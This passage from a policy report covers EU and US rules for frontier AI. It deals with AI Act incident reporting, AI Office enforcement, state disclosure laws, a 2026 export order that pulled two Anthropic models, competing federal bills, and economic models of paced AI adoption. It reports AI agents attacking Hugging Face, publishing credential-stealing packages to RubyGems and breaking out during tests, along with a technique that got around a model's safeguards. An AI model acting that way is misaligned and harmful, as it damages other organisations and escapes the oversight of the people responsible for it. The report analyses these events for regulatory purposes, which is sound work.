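- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face. But "property" in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. Read literally, the definition would exclude many cyberattacks by AI models, including some very costly ones.

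The Commission had already tried to fix this. Under its guidelines, serious incidents also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the code of practice has a similar provision. Neither is binding on companies or courts. It is unclear whether a breach "related to" a model includes attacks by the model as well as attacks on it. Herbosch thinks it does, partly because the guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, where the model is the attacker.

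Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part too. OpenAI had released it on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act. If an attack involved only internal models, a company could argue that it had no duty to report it.

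OpenAI had taken a narrower approach to an earlier incident. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company. OpenAI's reading of the law may have been defensible, but a regulator that depends on reports should not have to learn about such an attack by other means.

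Lawmakers could have rewritten the definition in the Omnibus. The mismatch was already known, since the Commission's guidelines had tried to work around it in 2025. Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could now amend its guidelines to cover attacks by models and some near misses, and promise to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. That would be much quicker than amending the Act again. However, a company that wanted to avoid reporting could still challenge the guidelines in court, so the definition needs to change eventually.

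### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For a year after the duties for general-purpose models began, the AI Office could not force companies to cooperate. It relied on discussions with each provider about risks and safeguards, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before getting it in June 2026.

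Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain models for testing, order safety measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor what customers do. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the office asked more than 30 companies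 how they comply with copyright law. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of incidents that companies don't report.

In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, 2026, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*). Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. According to a report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected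 the EU and what the companies had changed since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Any case will have to address the Act's exemption for research, because both companies' models broke out during testing. Some lawyers think the exemption puts these incidents beyond the Commission's reach, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

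Four months of questions is not long for a regulator using a new law, especially one with few specialists. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But questions mostly produce a company's own account of what it did. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on such self-declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Act allows the AI Office to test a model itself, or to appoint independent experts, if a company's information is not enough. The office would probably learn more from testing one of the models involved than from another round of questions.

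### How each part coped with change

The code of practice has fared better than the Act's high-risk part. Its drafters finished it in July 2025, more than two months late but before the duties it covers began. They also listed cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that companies must address, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. The standards bodies started earlier but had not finished their work when the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

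This does not prove that a code is always the better instrument. The code's safety chapter applies to a few very large companies with their own safety researchers, while the high-risk standards have to work for products as different as exam software and lifts. The high-risk rules also failed during preparation, before they were ever in force, and not because they became obsolete. Their focus on uses may even keep them relevant as the technology changes, since an unfair hiring decision does the same harm whatever kind of model produced it.

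The code has not prevented serious incidents either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it before their models attacked other organizations. The code's flexibility helped the EU name the right risks early, but this helps little if companies' safeguards fail and nobody outside the companies has tested them.

AI agents may be harder to regulate under both parts. The European Commission has called its thinking on how to regulate them preliminary. The code can at least cover agents as a source of the risks it already lists, but the high-risk part assumes that a product has an intended use, which is hard to state for an agent that can operate any software on a computer.

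### Whether the Act held back investment and products

Industry's main complaint is that the Act makes Europe less competitive. The Decision Magazine's *Europe’s AI Act Hits Its First Enforcement Phase* reports this warning from companies such as Airbus and Mercedes-Benz but gives no data. It also mentions that the United States already had far more private capital and AI talent, so an investment gap is weak evidence against the Act.

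Some companies launched AI products late in Europe, but the best-known cases mostly involved other laws. In 2024 Apple held back AI features and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Meta held back a model that year because of uncertainty over European regulation, and its main dispute with regulators was over training on personal data. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and most leading developers then signed the code of practice instead of leaving the market.

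The high-risk duties have never applied, so they cannot have directly stopped a product. They could still have discouraged investors, who care about the rules that will apply when a product is ready for sale. Companies also had to pay lawyers and engineers to prepare for unfinished requirements. These are reasonable arguments against passing a law long before its technical details are available, even if the duties are worthwhile.

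The postponement may provide better evidence of whether the high-risk duties were holding products back. If they were, launches of recruitment and credit-scoring tools in Europe should now rise relative to launches of AI products that the high-risk rules don't cover. A rush of launches just before December 2027 would be harder to interpret, because companies might only be trying to qualify for the grace period.

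## American rules for frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so developers can usually release a model without anyone's permission. Some states have passed laws requiring large developers to explain how they manage risks, and President Trump has set up a voluntary government review of new models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The department acted far faster than ordinary rulemaking would allow, but it gave no public reasons and relied on a doubtful reading of the law. The main bill in Congress would let the department act almost as fast but require it to justify its decision.

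### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 was the first state law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, less than nine months after its introduction, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the state took almost 20 months from that bill's introduction to enact a law.

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney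 general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as TensorFeed notes. Each fine would be at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity probably matters more.

New York's RAISE Act also took about nine months from its introduction to its signing in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Companies will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

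The Illinois legislature had passed its own frontier bill, SB 315, by early June 2026, and it became law in early July. The law made Illinois the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). California only makes companies describe how they use outside evaluators. Regulators could use an audit to check whether a company follows its own framework, which they can't do with a published document.

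States could pass these laws quickly partly because they did not have to settle technical questions first. In California, developers set their own risk thresholds and choose their own tests, so the law could take effect without the kind of standards that delayed the EU's high-risk rules. But a company can comply with a weak framework. The definitions may also become outdated. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

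### Federal attempts to override the states

Many AI companies would prefer a single national rule, and Congress can override state laws through preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage state laws with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

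The President can't repeal a state law, so his executive order relied on indirect pressure. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes plans to restrict broadband funding for states with AI laws the administration opposed. The Federal Trade Commission was also supposed to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what AI models produce. Neither the restrictions nor the explanation had appeared by April 2026, which left states unsure which laws they could enforce.

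A lawsuit quickly halted Colorado's AI law, which covered uses such as hiring and not frontier models specifically. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day the Justice Department joined the challenge, and that a court fully blocked enforcement three days later. State lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

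In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that combined national rules with a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The freeze applied to laws on developing AI models, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought it would leave states free to regulate how people use those models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

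### The order to cut off foreign nationals

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, announced that Anthropic was withdrawing both models from everyone. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

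Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) based on a copy. He told Anthropic it would need licences "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

The letter cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use its product. The department had previously sent such "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters take effect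 without the public notice and comment of ordinary rulemaking.

Applying export controls to Fable 5 required the department to treat use of the model over the internet as an export. Users receive answers to their questions but never receive the model file. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

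The department could reply that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train their own, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules allow companies to give foreign nationals in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled engineer might work out its source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible argument that some answers, such as those that help build tools for cyberattacks, were themselves controlled technology. But even under that argument, a ban on all use by foreigners makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

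An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department had acted without public comment and on uncertain legal authority, as the FAA did when it banned commercial drones in 2007. But the FAA kept companies from starting an activity, while Lutnick withdrew a product that people already used.

### Reasons for the order, and why it ended

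Officials and allies gave the government's account. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

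Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

If Anthropic's test results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also tested only the examples in Amazon's report, so the tests can't show whether a determined attacker could have used the same trick to get something worse.

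Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing group. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile without seeing CAISI's analysis.

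The department lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 it let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got it back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

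By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about ways around those safeguards, and computing power for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such flaws. The scale would measure how much a flaw adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have given both sides a better basis for their discussions in June.

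### The case for acting at once

Bailey calls the order "vibe policymaking", meaning a series of one-off deals with no clear standard. He points out that weaker models with the same vulnerability had been public since October 2025. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. An orderly process would have answered those questions before the model became unavailable.

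The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models that month, which counts against the explanation that they wanted to punish Anthropic.

The best argument for the order is that waiting could have been much worse. Suppose Amazon's technique had let anyone use Fable 5 to attack hospitals. A rule that took the average time in GAO's 2009 study would have arrived four years later, and even a month of consultation would have given attackers time to do serious damage. If Sacks's account is accurate, officials had also tried asking first. Fortune (2026) quotes a department spokesman who said the department had worked for two weeks to protect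 security while keeping America's lead in AI.

This is a good argument for a power to act within hours, but it doesn't justify issuing an order without reasons. Officials could have described the problem to Anthropic confidentially that evening and published a summary once the company had fixed it. The order was also poorly targeted. It legally allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but required a licence for some of the Anthropic researchers best able to repair it. It worked as a general recall only because the company couldn't sort its users by nationality.

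Customers bore most of the losses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that businesses could lose service wherever their software called one of the two models automatically. Some partners who lost Mythos 5 had been using it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems, so the order may have made those systems less secure. Eighteen days is short compared with the delays in drone regulation, and older models could do much of the same work, but no one seems to have estimated the total loss.

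### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. PBS reported that he had cancelled a signing planned for May 21 because he did not want to risk America's lead over China. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, the main change in the final version was to cut the review window from 90 days to 30.

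*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, makes the review depend on a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the government can help choose those partners. The public release may come some time after the release to partners. The order does not set up a similar review for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

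The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. But it does not ban licensing, because it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore require Anthropic to get a licence under export law ten days later.

Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. There is no public record of how many models developers have submitted, and outsiders cannot work out which models should have qualified because the threshold is classified.

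Two companies are known to have cooperated in some form. In June OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while the framework was being prepared. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release, and it promised broader access afterwards. But the testing did not protect Anthropic from the June order, so cooperating does not guarantee that a developer can keep a model on the market.

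Companies may feel that they have to follow the executive order's procedure anyway. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had said that officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. That pressure probably increases participation, but it also gives officials influence that no published rule limits.

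Voluntary programmes sometimes become binding. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes the government's 2014 cybersecurity guidelines, which became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017 and spread to companies that wanted government contracts. By contrast, President Obama's 2012 consumer privacy plan never became law, because the government had no similar influence over most companies' data practices. Frontier developers want government contracts, but a contract can mostly control what the government buys, and the greater danger may come from a model sold to everyone else.

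### Speed, legal force and appeal

The state laws, the June order and the voluntary review differ most in how quickly they can respond to a new danger and in what a company can do if it disagrees.

| | State laws | June 2026 order | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About nine months to pass in California and New York | Hours | Up to 30 days per model |
| Legal force | Fines for breaking disclosure duties | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
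| Public reasons | Published law and legislative debate | None in the letter | Classified tests and threshold |
| Appeal | Ordinary court proceedings | Lawsuit after losing access | No enforceable rights, but a developer can decline |

The state laws give companies the clearest rules but are useful mainly for learning about risks. If a company in California reports an incident after two weeks, the damage may already have spread. The June order could immediately stop the use of a dangerous model, but only while the developer still controlled access to it.

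The voluntary review would work best if testers found a problem before release and the developer agreed to fix it. If the developer disagreed with the testers, officials would have to fall back on export controls again, because the executive order gives them no way to settle the dispute.

### Who could block a model under the pending bills

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill developed the frontier part of their June draft. It was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

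The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent evaluator. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

The Secretary could then restrict the model, and could also do so without a referral. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the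 order, and could then go to court.

On October 16, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the draft as a translation of the company's earlier policy proposals, shared with a small number of offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court could block the model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

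| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal court |
| What they must find | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale |
| Earliest effect | Same day | Apparently the same day in an emergency | When the court rules |
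| Length | Until further notice | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | 45 days |

Safety advocates strongly preferred the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that under the draft, the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves, so they might compete by offering the least demanding checks. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and models that escape containment.

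Anthropic's wish for a judge is understandable after June, and a court would probably protect better against political favouritism than a hearing inside the department. But a judge could take days to understand a technical dispute while attackers used the model. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better for an emergency, because the Secretary can act first and must then defend the decision.

It is unclear whether Fable 5 would have met the bill's standard. The catastrophic risks the bill covers include help with a cyber weapon, if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic would have argued that other models offered the same help. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes information only if people can get it from something other than a general-purpose AI model. The department could therefore have argued that help from GPT-5.5 didn't count as publicly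 available. It would still have needed evidence that a disaster on the required scale was possible, and the flaws Anthropic described seem far short of that.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not stop another letter like the one in June, because Lutnick cited a different risk, use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could claim the same grounds.

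Both proposals would override state laws on frontier safety, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite its preemption wording, which it admitted was "not precise enough". The FRONTIER Act would give large developers up to a year after it passed to publish their frameworks. Unless the override was delayed by the same period, these developers could have no state or federal disclosure duties during that time.

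Other bills are less developed or have stalled. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold (Newsquawk, 2026).

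The FRONTIER Act would also depend on ordinary rulemaking for its details. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for evaluators. That is ambitious, given that the FAA usually missed its target of 450 days just to publish a proposal. Officials would have to review the framework requirements every year and the compute threshold every two years. They could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so the Act would not cover a dangerous model that needed less computation until Congress changed the law. Anthropic's draft starts at 10²⁵, which would cover more models, but it would not let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

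## Economic models of how fast to let a technology grow

American and European rules on frontier AI mostly require developers to explain and reduce risks, and none limits how fast AI may advance. Economists have started to model whether governments should set such a limit. Their answers depend mainly on whether a harm is permanent and on how regulators discover it. Slow growth makes sense if the harm is permanent and regulators can discover it through waiting or testing. If they can discover the harm only through use but can reverse it, holding the technology back mostly wastes time. Short drone flights are close to the second case, while frontier AI has features of both.

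### What waiting is worth

Suppose a new technology would bring $10 million a year in benefits but has a 20 percent chance of also doing $40 million of damage a year. Its expected value is $10 million minus 20 percent of $40 million, or $2 million a year. A government that plans for two years and can't learn more about the risk should allow the technology at once, for an expected gain of $4 million.

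Now suppose that researchers will know after one year whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody uses it. A government that waits will allow the technology only if it is safe, so it has an 80 percent chance of gaining $10 million in the second year, an expected value of $8 million. If adoption is permanent, allowing the technology at once is still worth only $4 million. Waiting would be worth $2 million without the information, so the information adds $6 million. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and an assessment of any delay should count it along with other kinds of learning.

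| How the government learns | First-year choice | Value if adoption is reversible | Value if adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the harm | Allow | $10 million | $4 million |
| Time reveals the harm | Wait | $8 million | $8 million |
| Only use reveals the harm | Allow | $10 million | $4 million |
| Only use reveals the harm | Wait | $2 million | $2 million |

Waiting is better than adopting now only when the harm becomes clear over time and adoption is permanent. If adoption is reversible, the government can allow the technology, collect the first year's benefits, and stop if the technology proves harmful.

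### Why gradual adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology such as AI that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have a disastrous use, and the damage would grow with its abilities. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have switched. A sector should switch when:

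**Extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × future losses if stuck**

The chance that a new technology is disastrous falls as years pass without a disaster, so sectors where the damage would be small should adopt it first and the others should follow. In the model's main example, that chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance is still about 8 percent. Full adoption therefore takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

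Surprisingly, adoption takes almost 60 years if the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, because the potential damage grows faster too. This result depends heavily on the 4 percent discount rate. At that rate, net damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent and $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the $500 falls to $83. The general case for gradual adoption is more convincing than the 60-year estimate.

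Faster improvement is a reason to adopt a technology sooner if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation prevents misuse. But companies adopt too early if they ignore some of the damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each sector could correct this, although the government would need to know a lot about each one. They also propose letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while high-damage ones wait until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it has little in common with the FCA's supervised trials.

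### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) questions the assumption that regulators learn just as much about a technology's harms without adoption. Some harms are hard to assess in a laboratory, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the possible replacement of workers by AI.

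In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. If adoption is reversible, this favours a faster start. In the example above, a government that could learn nothing should refuse the technology if the chance of harm is over 25 percent. If a year of full use would reveal the harm, trying it is worthwhile up to 40 percent. (The formula in Gans's draft gives 67 percent, apparently because of a sign error.)

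When adoption is permanent, it is best to start with only some users. With a 20 percent chance of harm, letting two-thirds of users adopt in the first year is worth about $4.7 million, compared with $4 million for letting everyone adopt, because the government still learns a good deal while committing itself to less. With a 26 percent chance of harm, a government that could learn nothing should refuse adoption, but one that learns from use should let nearly half of users start.

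A trial can provide some of this information before a general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or have the product tested in a sandbox, then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone do not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes.

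### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Scaling up reveals information (learning by doing), and so does the passage of time (learning by waiting). The firm may know more than the regulator. It also wants to expand more than is best for society, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

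Their rule caps the technology's scale in each period based on the evidence so far. Suppose a regulator lets a company make up to 1,000 drone deliveries a day in the first year. The cap might rise to 10,000 in the second year if the flights go well, but only to 2,000 if drones keep coming close to helicopters. The company may fly less than the cap allows, and it pays no tax on flights within the cap.

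The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The first theorem shows that no other rule has a better worst case when the regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's. If the firm expands to the cap, the regulator gets the result it would have chosen. If the firm stops earlier despite being keen to expand, its reason for caution should matter to society too.

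The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. It shows that, among the rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never want to replace partway through. For example, if the rule also rewarded the firm for expanding up to the cap, the regulator would later want to cancel the reward so that a firm with bad news would stop sooner.

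The regulator must measure the technology's scale, gather its own evidence of danger and enforce the cap, but it doesn't need to know the firm's motives or see its private tests. It must also put values on the benefits and harms, because the theorems don't supply them. Flights are fairly easy to count, but AI has no equally good measure, since training computation becomes a poorer guide to ability as methods improve.

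### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

Delay can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and a limit on how late development can run, when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

The model follows one AI company from when AI fully automates software engineering until AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later AI model.

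Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a loss of human control. The company can take up to 12 months longer before a rival catches up, so it has 30 months in all.

Without any safety research, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If it puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take 34 months, and no rule would make it possible to keep both promises. Keeping both requires safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

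Gan then finds a plan that works at 69 percent. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety and then develops its AI along the original path, a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so the original research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest also goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months. Gan puts this loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

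A government seems very unlikely to order a company to turn away all its customers for two and a half years. If the regulator could be confident that safety research is as productive as assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of safety work would give up only 4.1 percent of the value of service and also leave a risk of 8 percent. Measuring how much safety research reduces danger would therefore be very valuable, but nobody has done it.

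Slowing development can even increase the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches development to 30 months by restricting research raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous AI models are in use for longer. Enforcement is also difficult, because outside assessors would have to estimate the monthly risk of something that has never happened, and the regulator would have to check that the company's safety work really was safety work. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety work is hard to distinguish from work on capabilities.

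The 75 percent risk is a judgment, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk would make the productivity requirements easier to meet if the ceiling stayed the same, but Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the requirements don't change.

### Drones and frontier AI compared

Drones fit Gans's case for learning through use quite well, because the FAA can order a company to stop flying and the aircraft do not copy themselves. The years under the ban produced little evidence about collisions. Parts became cheaper and sensors improved during that time, but companies would probably have improved both faster with more customers.

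A cap on the number of flights that rose with the evidence would have suited flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA could have started by allowing 30,000 flights without observers over nearly empty land. If none hit an aircraft, the agency could have been 95 percent confident that the collision rate in those conditions was below 1 in 10,000 flights, and then allowed more flights or busier areas. BEYOND had far too few flights without observers for this. The method would not work near airliners, where even one collision could be disastrous.

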